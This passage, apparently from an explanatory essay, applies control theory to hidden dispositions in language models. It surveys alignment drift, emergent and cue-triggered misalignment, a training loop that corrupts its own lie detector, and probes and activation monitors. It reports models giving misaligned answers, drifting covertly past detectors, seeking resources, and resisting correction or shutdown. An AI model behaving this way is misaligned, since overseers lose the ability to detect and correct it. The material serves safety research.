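Here p(t) gives the effect that a small change in each part of the state at step t would have on the final test. Its equation is the dual of the forward equation. If the owl numbers stop at step E, d is zero from then on, so p(t+1)ᵀx(t+1) = p(t+1)ᵀA(t)x(t) = p(t)ᵀx(t). The product stays constant until the end, where it equals the difference in the test result, so that difference is p(E)ᵀx(E). The vector p(E) depends on the later training and the test, and x(E) depends on the earlier training. A large x(E) has no effect on the test result if it is perpendicular to p(E).

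A simple example is a model whose output is a weighted sum of two features. The final test measures only the first weight, and earlier training has raised the second by 1, so x(E) = (0, 1) and a test at step E detects nothing. If the features tend to appear together in later examples, the raised second weight makes the outputs too high, and gradient descent lowers both weights. If one feature tends to be positive when the other is negative, gradient descent lowers the second weight and raises the first. The table shows the result after eight updates with a step size of 0.1, when each feature has a mean square of 1.

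| Correlation of the features in later data | p(E) | Effect on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.47, −0.20) | −0.20 |
| 0 | (0.43, 0) | 0 |
| −0.5 | (0.47, 0.20) | +0.20 |

Xu designed the three continuations to produce such a contrast, using the direction in weight space that the test measures. The effects of ordinary training are less extreme. Across 42 continuations with randomly ordered data, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. The equations predicted the sign correctly in all 42, but only when they included all eight later updates. With the first four or fewer, they did worse than simple baselines, so a developer at the checkpoint couldn't have reliably predicted the sign without knowing the later data.

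The engineered experiment on Llama comes closest to showing a clean test result that later changes. When training on the owl numbers stopped, the average effect on the test was −0.001. Eight updates later it was −0.131, −0.017 or +0.090, depending on which training followed, although the differences in the state were almost equal in size. After 16 updates, the effects were −0.299, −0.017 and +0.241.

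The models were small, with at most 1.1 billion parameters, and the training runs were very short. When Llama wrote text freely, the effect was indistinguishable from noise. The mechanism isn't specific to traits. In one comparison on Qwen, owl numbers shifted the answers to chat-style prompts by 0.068, and random gradients of the same size shifted them by 0.082. Xu also proves that the standard optimizer's updates can be run backwards exactly, so two different states never become identical under the same later training. But the proof sets no minimum size for the difference between them, so the difference may become too small to matter.

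### Observability that depends on the input

In a linear system, the choice of input doesn't affect whether a hidden state can be found, because the operator can subtract the input's effect. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, point out that this is not true of nonlinear systems. A nonlinear system counts as observable if, for any two states, some input distinguishes them, even if other inputs may not.

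A system with a hidden constant z is enough to show the difference:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)z

y(k) = x(k)

When u = 0, the output stays the same whatever z is. When u = 1, it rises by z at each step, and when u = −1, it falls by z. The later training data plays the role of u in Xu's experiment, and the system prompt does in the wolf experiment. The habit of answering in French likewise appears only when the prompt contains a female name.

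Hermann and Krener's rank test generalizes Kalman's. It collects the gradients of the outputs, of their rates of change under each constant input, of the rates of change of those rates, and so on. If these gradients span every dimension at some state, that state can be distinguished from nearby ones. In a continuous-time version of the example, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, u), so the system passes if the operator can apply a nonzero u. Passing therefore doesn't show that an operator who always applies zero can distinguish the states. Hermann and Krener also warn that distinguishing two states may take a long time or require moving the system far from where it started.

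Training adds a further complication because A(t) changes with the data and the weights. Hermann and Krener handle time-varying systems by treating time as another state variable, and *Rank Conditions for Observability and Controllability for Time-varying Nonlinear Systems* (2020) extends the nonlinear rank tests to them.

A clean result at one checkpoint therefore applies only to that checkpoint and the prompts the testers used. More varied prompts can expose a disposition that is already in the weights. To find one that will appear only after later updates, testers have to test again after those updates or compare the complete training state, including the optimizer's memory, with that of a control run. If developers stop training and release only the weights, the momentum stored in that memory can have no further effect. But the developers' tests can't cover the changes made when someone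 else fine-tunes the released model.

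## Whether unmeasured dispositions of language models drift

In the experiments with owls and wolves, researchers tried to change a disposition. Most retraining has other aims, such as teaching a model a new task, but it may also change dispositions that no test covers. Such a disposition might be unstable, it might be neutral and wander under random disturbances, or training aimed at something else might push it steadily in one direction.

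### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, November 2025) calls an AI system aligned if it follows its developers' specification. The paper's Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable metrics. It gives the example of agents whose attitudes change as their long-term memory grows. Developers retrain an agent whenever a lie detector reveals a change, which realigns the agent until it drifts again. Agents that the detector misses stay misaligned, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common.

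One argument for the hypothesis is an analogy with thermodynamics. Heat concentrated in a warm pot is a very specific arrangement, and the random motion of molecules spreads it through a cold room. A burner can keep the pot warm, but only until its fuel runs out. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so random changes to a model's weights or memory should tend to destroy it. Selection by developers can preserve alignment, as the burner preserves the pot's heat. Clymer and colleagues think this selection may eventually fail too, because a language model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws.

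They then raise an objection to their own argument. Developers correct misalignment that they can see, so a drifting model has to end up misaligned in a way that escapes every detector. That is a very specific arrangement too, and entropy alone gives no reason to move from one specific arrangement to another. The hypothesis therefore needs a further argument, the counting argument, which makes three claims:

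- Covertly misaligned models occupy a much larger region of the space of possible weights than aligned models that perform equally well.
- Paths of low loss connect the two regions, so training does not block the way.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to be in the larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested these claims. The second claim effectively means that some directions from alignment to covert misalignment are neutral. Even if all three claims are true, the drift could take a very long time, since random steps take about a hundred times as long to reach a region ten times as far away.

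### A population that loses its fastest drifters

To estimate how fast drift might be, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at first. Each agent has a drift probability, its chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and is either detectable or undetectable. Developers replace detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose attributes come from the current population. Alignment fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

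A simplified version shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose drift probabilities are at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of the agents that drift escape detection. Copies of agents that are still aligned replace the other 99%. An agent with drift probability q stays aligned for t steps with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the agents most prone to drift disappear first. After t steps, the average drift probability among aligned agents is 1/(t + 2), and the next step adds about 0.01/(t + 2) to the misaligned share. The misaligned share therefore grows as 0.01 ln t, or about two percentage points for every tenfold increase in steps.

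| Steps | Misaligned share if drift probabilities start between 0 and 1 | Misaligned share if they start between 0.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 66% |

In the last column, every agent has at least a 1% chance of drifting at each step, so selection can't slow the drift below that rate. Clymer and colleagues found a similar sensitivity. When they started with fewer slow drifters, much more misalignment became undetectable before the drift slowed. They conclude that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast.

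In their simulation, replacements can also inherit undetectability, which the simplified version leaves out. Both versions assume that the same drift probability governs visible and hidden drift. If hidden drift had a separate cause, removing the agents that drift visibly would not slow it.

### A detector that each correction weakens

The second toy model uses gradient descent on four parameters: capability, alignment a, the detector's bias b and the detector's noise. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading, which without noise is a + b, capped at 1. Training also occasionally lowers alignment slightly.

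As long as a + b is at least 1, the reading stays at its maximum and nothing corrects the nudges. Once the sum falls below 1, gradient descent raises a and b equally, because both raise the reading by the same amount. Suppose a starts at 1, b starts at 0, and each nudge lowers a by δ. After n nudges and the corrections they trigger,

a = 1 − nδ/2

b = nδ/2

With δ = 0.001, a thousand nudges leave the model only half aligned, while the detector still reads 1. The corrections only halve the rate of decline. They control the sum a + b but can't affect the difference a − b, just as a shared input can't affect the difference between Gilbert's two identical systems. The difference is a neutral mode under a steady push, so it keeps drifting.

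Noise in the detector makes this worse. It sometimes produces a low reading for a perfectly aligned model, which causes training to increase the bias. With the extra bias, alignment can then fall without lowering the reading.

The outcome changes if weakening the detector also makes the model less capable. A lie detector might rely on internal representations that the model also needs for writing code, for example. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty on the detector's bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. Suppose this penalty lowers the bias b by r at each step, and the nudges lower alignment a by d per step on average. To keep a + b at 1, the corrections must raise both a and b by (r + d)/2. Alignment then changes by (r − d)/2 per step, so it recovers if r is greater than d and keeps falling if r is smaller. The penalty works like leakage in an adaptive controller, with an unbiased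 detector as its reference value. Developers could not freely choose r, however, because it depends on how much the model's abilities rely on the same representations as the detector.

The simulation also assumes that every nudge pushes toward misalignment. If nudges of the same size raised alignment as often as they lowered it, a thousand of them would typically change it by a few hundredths instead of by half. The simulation shows what a steady push would do to a model with a corruptible detector, but it can't show that training pushes this way.

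### The authors' own fine-tuning tests

Clymer and colleagues also looked for drift in real models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewards nor penalizes alignment. They then gave the model emails in which obeying the law conflicted with protecting itself. In one, the model had to advise on a proposed law requiring off-switches for AI systems, and could exaggerate the technical difficulties to keep its freedom.

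Llama barely changed. In OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, misalignment rose during the same kind of training and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

They judge the hypothesis probably false for current models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model with no training in honesty or harmlessness, still wrote mostly benign reasoning. Most of the misalignment they had seen resembled characters in the pretraining text or behavior that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals a model had reached by chance. They leave open whether more capable models will drift, since those models may train for longer, accumulate more memories and hide their dispositions better.

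### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training can change unmeasured dispositions quickly when the data favors a change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

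Two control experiments suggest that the content of the training data, not fine-tuning itself, caused the broad misalignment. In the first, the model learned to answer the same requests with secure code. In the second, it learned the same insecure answers, but users had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither version became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code thus acted as an input that changed a disposition the training loss did not measure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the change as an erosion of the model's earlier alignment.

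Later replications found effects of very different sizes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Craig Dickson's study of nine open models, in which 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. Such low rates are hard to compare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, but many studies use only eight questions, asked repeatedly.

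Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same subject as the training data. If a behavior's rate is r before training and r′ after it, their measure of the change is

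Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts, which was possible for 12 of the datasets, produced changes near zero.

Both extremes may be misleading. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, so the input may have had little effect on it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

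Their results depended heavily on the choice of test. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced, but increased discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above. Training on misleading mathematics data also left the score on those questions at zero, but increased deception by 0.31.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

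A developer who notices emergent misalignment might dilute the harmful data with harmless examples, or train on harmless examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that after either method, a model can pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the harmful data. A request to write the answer as a Python string can trigger such answers in models trained on insecure code, as can a note that the answer is for a class in models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose.

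| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
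| Insecure code for an educational purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be an everyday topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them contained both fish and poison, and the rest contained neither. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user who was bored on a road trip.

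Mixing in harmless chat improved the standard results much more than the answers given with a cue. Training on harmless chat afterwards worked better, leaving GPT-4o's rate below 1% even with the cue. The later training therefore affected most of the hidden disposition, although its examples had nothing to do with code. The last row of the table shows that one of the original controls, stating a legitimate purpose, did not fully prevent the change in GPT-4.1, although GPT-4o showed almost none.

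### Drift at known doses

Kaplan's experiment measured how a disposition changes as the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data rises from 0% to 100%. Every training set contained answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the second of which can reason before it answers. The main test measured self-interest. It used 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would decline more resources, access or autonomy than its task required.

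Kaplan first checked the test by having every version of the models answer all the questions twice. The two sets differed significantly in only 2 of 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model declined, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
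|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning off, the change in Qwen grew steadily with the share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data, but with reasoning on, tests of the same weights detected nothing until that share reached 90%. At 75%, about 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning removed roughly four-fifths of the change. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of cases, so as far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not hiding bad intentions behind good answers. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it.

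A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have passed the 75% model, but a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would have seen very different behavior, so the reasoning setting is part of the sensor. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations with reasoning off, and these measurements changed steadily with the dose.

### What harmless training changes

Correct medical advice did not make either of Kaplan's models more self-interested, but it did weaken their disposition to refuse harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the test had only 35 questions, but the effect is well known. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that as few as 100 harmless examples can substantially disrupt refusals. Choosing examples whose gradients conflict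 less with safety training reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics or programming and measured a wider range of dispositions, covering 15 aspects of alignment such as truthfulness, power-seeking and willingness to accept shutdown. After the models learned to imitate worked solutions, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and measure had improved, 30 had worsened and two had not changed. The average size of the change was 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points after reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task.

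Declines and improvements were split nearly evenly, which resembles movement without a preferred direction. If harmless training generally pushed models toward misalignment, declines should have clearly outnumbered improvements. However, one Qwen model became steadily worse at following instructions as it trained on mathematics, with its score falling 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. Other measures partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from their starting point.

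Elcock and colleagues tested a penalty for diverging from the reference model on two of the models, and the strongest penalty lowered the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3. It therefore limited changes in dispositions that the training tasks did not measure, even though such a penalty does not oppose changes that leave the responses to the training prompts unchanged. Evidently many of these dispositions share weights with the trained task. The penalty also reversed some improvements.

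### A push, or an instability?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculated what purely random updates would do. In a model with n weights, a random update of length η reduces a safety skill by an average of about

η² Tr(F)/2n

where the matrix F measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects that skill, and Tr(F) is the sum of its diagonal entries. If only d directions matter, about d/n of the update's squared length lies along them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in eight million. Random updates should therefore be almost harmless, yet Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps of harmless training. Updates must have some structure that random noise lacks.

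They propose that the fine-tuning loss steers the weights into sensitive directions. The first update may avoid those directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move. Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as the square of training time early on, and the loss of safety at least as the fourth power. Take a loss with one weight x for the new task and one weight y that affects safety:

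L = ½(x − 1)² + ½xy + ½y²

If both weights start at zero, the gradient has no component along y at first. As x rises, the middle term pushes y below zero. Between times 0.1 and 0.2, y² grows 14-fold. But y eventually settles at −0.67, where the gradient is zero.

Springer and colleagues call their assumptions the Alignment Instability Condition, but the safety weight in this example is not unstable in Kalman's sense, because its deviation does not cause further deviation. Training on the new task pushes the weight, and that push eventually stops. Their experiments measured how much updates overlapped with sensitive directions. This overlap distinguished most harmful datasets from harmless ones when all the weights were trainable, but the experiments did not test the fourth-power law.

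A steady change can look sudden if a test detects it only past a threshold, so a sudden change in behavior doesn't prove instability either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that three of six studies of emergent misalignment found that it began abruptly during training. But in Kaplan's experiment, Qwen's answers changed abruptly between doses of 75% and 90% with reasoning on, and gradually with reasoning off, though the weights were the same.

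The evidence for a push is much stronger. The change in Kaplan's models grew with the share of harmful answers, and the matched controls of Domingues and colleagues hardly changed. Random wandering would also move different training runs in different directions. When Kaplan repeated the 100% dose on Qwen with another random seed, self-interest changed by 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 the first time. Two runs can't rule out a random component, but it was evidently small compared with the effect of the data.

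The evidence that random disturbances make neutral dispositions drift is suggestive at best. The balanced results of Elcock and colleagues are consistent with such drift, but many separate pushes in different directions could also produce them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to repeat the same harmless training many times with different seeds, and continue it long enough to see whether the runs spread out.

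None of these experiments found a disposition that kept growing after the push stopped. They were not designed to find one, since none gave a model the kind of growing memory through which a disposition could strengthen itself in Clymer and colleagues' scenario.

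## Measuring and steering a model from the inside

In most of these experiments, researchers judged a model by its answers, so they could miss a disposition if they asked the wrong questions. Developers can also look inside their models. They have every weight, and they can record the activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Few engineers can measure a physical system so completely. But these billions of numbers help only if someone can work out from them what the model is disposed to do, and correction also requires a way to change that disposition.

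### A proposal to correct values by feedback

In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that feedback could keep an AI system's values on course as it continues to learn. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Many people who worry about RSI assume that developers must give the first system exactly the right values because they could not correct it later. Millidge compares this to sending a rocket to Mars with no way to adjust its course after launch. No launch angle could be accurate enough for such a trip, but real spacecraft need only a roughly right angle because they have sensors and thrusters to correct their course.

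For an AI system, the sensors would be evaluations, adversarial tests and interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model's internal computations represent. Millidge calls observability "theoretically almost total", because developers can inspect the weights, activations and code, but expects that achieving it in practice will require significant advances in interpretability. The actuators, or means of correction, would include further training, direct edits to the weights and additions to the activations. Together they must cover every independent way values can vary. Each must also move the model in a known direction, and move it further when applied more strongly.

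Kalman's tests support the requirement that actuators cover every dimension, at least for a model that isn't training. In general, inputs don't have to act on every dimension directly, because the system's dynamics can carry their effects to other dimensions. But weights stay fixed between updates, so A is the identity matrix, AB = B, and inputs reach only the directions they act on directly. Likewise, CA = C, so repeating a test on unchanged weights can average out noise but can't reveal a new direction.

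### Pessimistic and optimistic uses of the theory

Earlier writers on alignment compared it to driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. No one can compute every turn of the wheel in advance, so the car needs sensors, and an AI system will need fresh information about what people want as the world changes. They also noted that people don't fully know their own values, whereas the driver knows the destination.

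*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same theory, listing uncontrollability and unobservability among the impossibility results that count against full control of advanced AI. But Kalman's theorems provide a test that some systems pass and others fail, and Yampolskiy does not apply it to an AI system. The paper also defines observability by external outputs alone, whereas Millidge relies on access to the model's internals.

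Another of Yampolskiy's arguments comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A regulator that acts only on a measured error loses its source of information as it succeeds, since a perfect regulator would always measure zero error. Adaptive controllers have a similar problem, because they can learn little about their parameters from small errors. However, Ashby's argument rules out only perfect regulation, not keeping the error within a limit.

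Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, and illustrates this with a small model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the vector of the model's n weights, u is the update the developer chooses, ξ is random noise in training, and y is a single score, such as toxicity, with measurement noise v. Every weight is controllable because u can be any vector, but only one weighted sum of the weights is observable. This is because A is the identity matrix and C has the single row cᵀ, so stacking C, CA and so on gives n identical rows.

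Perrier estimates the weights from y with a Kalman filter, the standard method for noisy readings, and uses the filter's steady state. If the noise acts in more than one direction, the filter has no steady state, because noise keeps accumulating in the unmeasured neutral directions. The example therefore shows the danger of a single safety score better than it shows a solution. Reading the weights directly would remove this uncertainty, but the developer would still need to know which weights to aim for.

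### The missing measure

That is the central objection readers of Millidge's essay raised. One wrote that developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. Access to the weights doesn't solve this, because developers can compute only quantities that have a known formula, and nobody has a formula that turns weights into a measure of, say, willingness to deceive. Kalman's theory assumes the matrix C is known, but interpretability researchers have to discover its relevant rows.

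The best reply to the problem of specifying a target is that feedback doesn't require a complete description of good values. Millidge writes of keeping a model within an aligned region, much as US reactor rules require fuel to stay within limits. Developers could set limits on deception or on attempts to gain power and leave much else unspecified. They would still have to think of the right limits, and a value error that none of them covered would not count as a deviation.

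The same reader argued that a reliable measure would make control theory unnecessary, because developers could simply change the weights in whatever direction improved it. This is true if the measure stays accurate for all the weights the search passes through. But following the gradient of a measurement is itself feedback, and it can change the measurement's flaws along with the thing measured, as in the simulation where training biased its own lie detector. The reader acknowledged this danger and said that feedback control would not help with it, because a controller depends on accurate readings. Control theory doesn't remove that limit, but it can help developers work out which errors the measure doesn't detect and whether those errors would grow, if they know enough about the dynamics, which another reader doubted.

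Millidge suggests that some current models, such as Claude, may already be well enough aligned for feedback to keep them so. One reader objected that pessimists expect the first systems to have the wrong goals from the start, rather than a small error that grows. On this view, those systems accept correction only because they aren't yet capable enough to see the advantage of resisting it. In that case, feedback could correct the error only if a sensor detected it before it showed in the system's behavior.

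### Delays and sudden changes

Millidge also warns about delay. Suppose an error grows by a tenth at each step, and the controller subtracts a fixed multiple of an old reading. If the reading is at least ten steps old, no multiple stabilizes the system, because any correction strong enough to stop the growth makes the error swing back and forth ever more widely. A controller can still succeed if it predicts the present error from the old reading and its own past corrections, but with a ten-step delay, a disturbance grows 2.6-fold before it appears in a reading. Neutral errors are easier to correct, since a weak enough correction works with any fixed delay.

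Unlike reactor operators, AI developers can pause training, run tests for as long as they like and correct the model before continuing. Millidge proposes doing this after every round of self-improvement, and thinks it would be feasible if each round takes weeks or months of retraining. Developers can also save the weights before each round and go back to them later.

These options partly answer the objection that a model's values may change abruptly. The readers who raised it noted that self-improvement proceeds in finite steps, and that a system might behave differently once its capabilities pass some threshold. Pausing to test the system after each step catches a sudden change if the tests can detect it, but not if the change has no effect until the system meets a situation the tests leave out.

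### How to extract a persona vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). It is an attempt to supply one row of the missing C. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

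The model answers a set of questions under instructions to show the trait, and answers them again under instructions to avoid it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

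where h is the list of activations in one chosen layer. To measure the trait in a new answer, one computes vᵀh. A higher value means that the activations lie further in the direction of the trait. The reading takes little computation once the activations are available, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging the text.

The reading, which is the dot product of the model's activations with a trait vector v, needs to be checked against other measurements. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares it with another language model's ratings of how strongly each answer expresses the trait, and with the model's behavior, such as how much money it shares in a game. The comparison with behavior is essential when someone steers the model by adding αv to its activations. This immediately raises the reading by α|v|² whatever v represents, so a higher reading alone doesn't show that the trait has become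 stronger.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to monitor fine-tuning, and found that the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait. Developers could therefore use these shifts to look for emergent misalignment without finding the prompts that trigger it. But each vector measures only one direction. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model has 4,096 activations per layer for each word fragment, so ten persona vectors leave at least 4,086 directions in that layer unmeasured. The correlation was also measured for traits that researchers chose in advance, so it is weak evidence about other traits.

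Extraction can also fail for the traits that matter most. The method needs examples of the model showing the trait, and a model that refuses to show it provides none. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found such traits in open models. For at least one, the researchers extracted a direction from a related model with different fine-tuning and transferred it successfully. So a trait can be present in the activations even when the standard procedure can't find it. The paper leaves open whether persona vectors in general carry over between models and survive further fine-tuning. If they don't, developers will have to extract them again as training proceeds.

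### A belief that the next word does not reveal

Nobody knows the correct value of a model's sycophancy, so the accuracy of a persona vector is hard to judge. Artificial sequences, such as those generated by a hidden Markov model, avoid this problem. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who knows the rules of the process and sees the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities, called the belief state, contain all the information in the past symbols that helps predict future ones.

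Part of the belief state may not affect the prediction of the next symbol. Suppose a process is in state X or state Y. In either state it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the symbol after that is always 0 if the process was in X and always 1 if it was in Y. An observer who is 90% sure of X and another who is 90% sure of Y make the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. If d is the difference between their beliefs, then Cd = 0 but CAd is not zero. The difference is observable in Kalman's sense because later outputs would reveal it, even though the current output doesn't.

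In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the correct belief state can be estimated from a language model's activations. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer the rules from the symbols alone. Near the end of each sequence, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that estimates the correct belief state, on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others.

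At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief state. When the researchers paired the activations with shuffled belief states, the probes explained almost nothing. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the belief state better than is possible from the exact next-symbol probabilities alone, so the activations contained part of the belief that those probabilities leave out. In a third family, the probes' advantage depended on the settings. They had no advantage in the fourth, as the theory predicts, because the next-symbol probabilities there determine the whole belief.

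This is good evidence for the sensor half of Millidge's proposal. But Balcells and colleagues could fit their probes because they knew what to look for and could calculate the right answer at every position. Developers don't have a set of right answers for fitting a probe to a value error. It is also unclear whether the models use the hidden part of the belief for later predictions.

### Information that a model keeps but stops using

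A probe can detect information that no longer influences the model. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on hidden Markov models in which each hidden state combines a task variable with a second variable. They then trained the networks further, using either a reward that depended only on the task variable or labels that did not depend on the second variable. Afterwards, they tested whether a probe could still read the second variable and whether the network's decisions still responded to it.

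After supervised fine-tuning, a probe could read the part that affects the next symbol 98% as well as before, but the network's decisions responded to it only 15% as strongly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model reached the same reward, and the decisions responded as strongly as before. A monitor that relied on the probe would give almost the same reading for both networks, although the supervised network uses the information far less. The researchers told the networks apart by changing the earlier symbols and checking whether the decision changed.

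The reading also depends on the type of probe. Li and colleagues shrank the relevant part of a set of activations to 3% of its size without losing any information. An ordinary linear probe still explained 95% of the variation. A probe with a penalty on large weights, which many researchers use to avoid overfitting, explained 14% and would have suggested that the information was nearly gone.

Under strong weight decay, the part of the second variable that doesn't affect the next symbol nearly disappeared. After 50,000 training steps, transformers whose objective gave them no reason to keep the variable retained at most 1.2% of that part's original readability. Weight decay worked as leakage does in an adaptive controller, and it would just as readily wear away a value that developers want but don't measure. When training penalized leaving the reference model, 64% of the readability survived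 the same weight decay.

In larger models, ordinary post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) left this kind of information in place. Li and colleagues compared three Qwen models before and after post-training and found that the share of the belief state a probe could explain changed by at most five percentage points. So later training may stop a model from acting on a distinction without removing that distinction from the model, and further training might lead the model to act on it again.

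### Monitors in use at Anthropic

Companies now run monitors of this kind on their own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work to building safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the information a monitor needs may exist only in the activations.

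According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production. The team doesn't yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its more ambitious aim of reverse-engineering models.

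The tools are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on a method for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The earlier version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations into clusters and gives little weight to those with poor readings, and it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

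Judging by the experiments, observability is nearly total for weights and activations, high for quantities researchers can calculate independently, and unknown for the model's own values. Kalman's theory also assumes that the relation between a system's state and its readings stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that can adapt to its monitors.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Millidge also proposes that developers have adequate actuators, or ways to influence a model. The simplest way to influence a language model is to prompt it. In 2023 Aman Bhargava and colleagues found that a short prompt could make even some very unlikely words the model's most likely next word.

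In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended the question to conversations. In their definition, a property of the output, such as a certain level of formality, is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. A model is controllable over a range of values of that property if every value is reachable from every opening. In the experiments they relaxed this to 90% of openings.

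They treat the model as a black box and sample prompts at random. Suppose they divide the outputs into N groups, and a prompt lands in a certain group with probability p. The chance that m prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. To find every group with at least this probability, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p)

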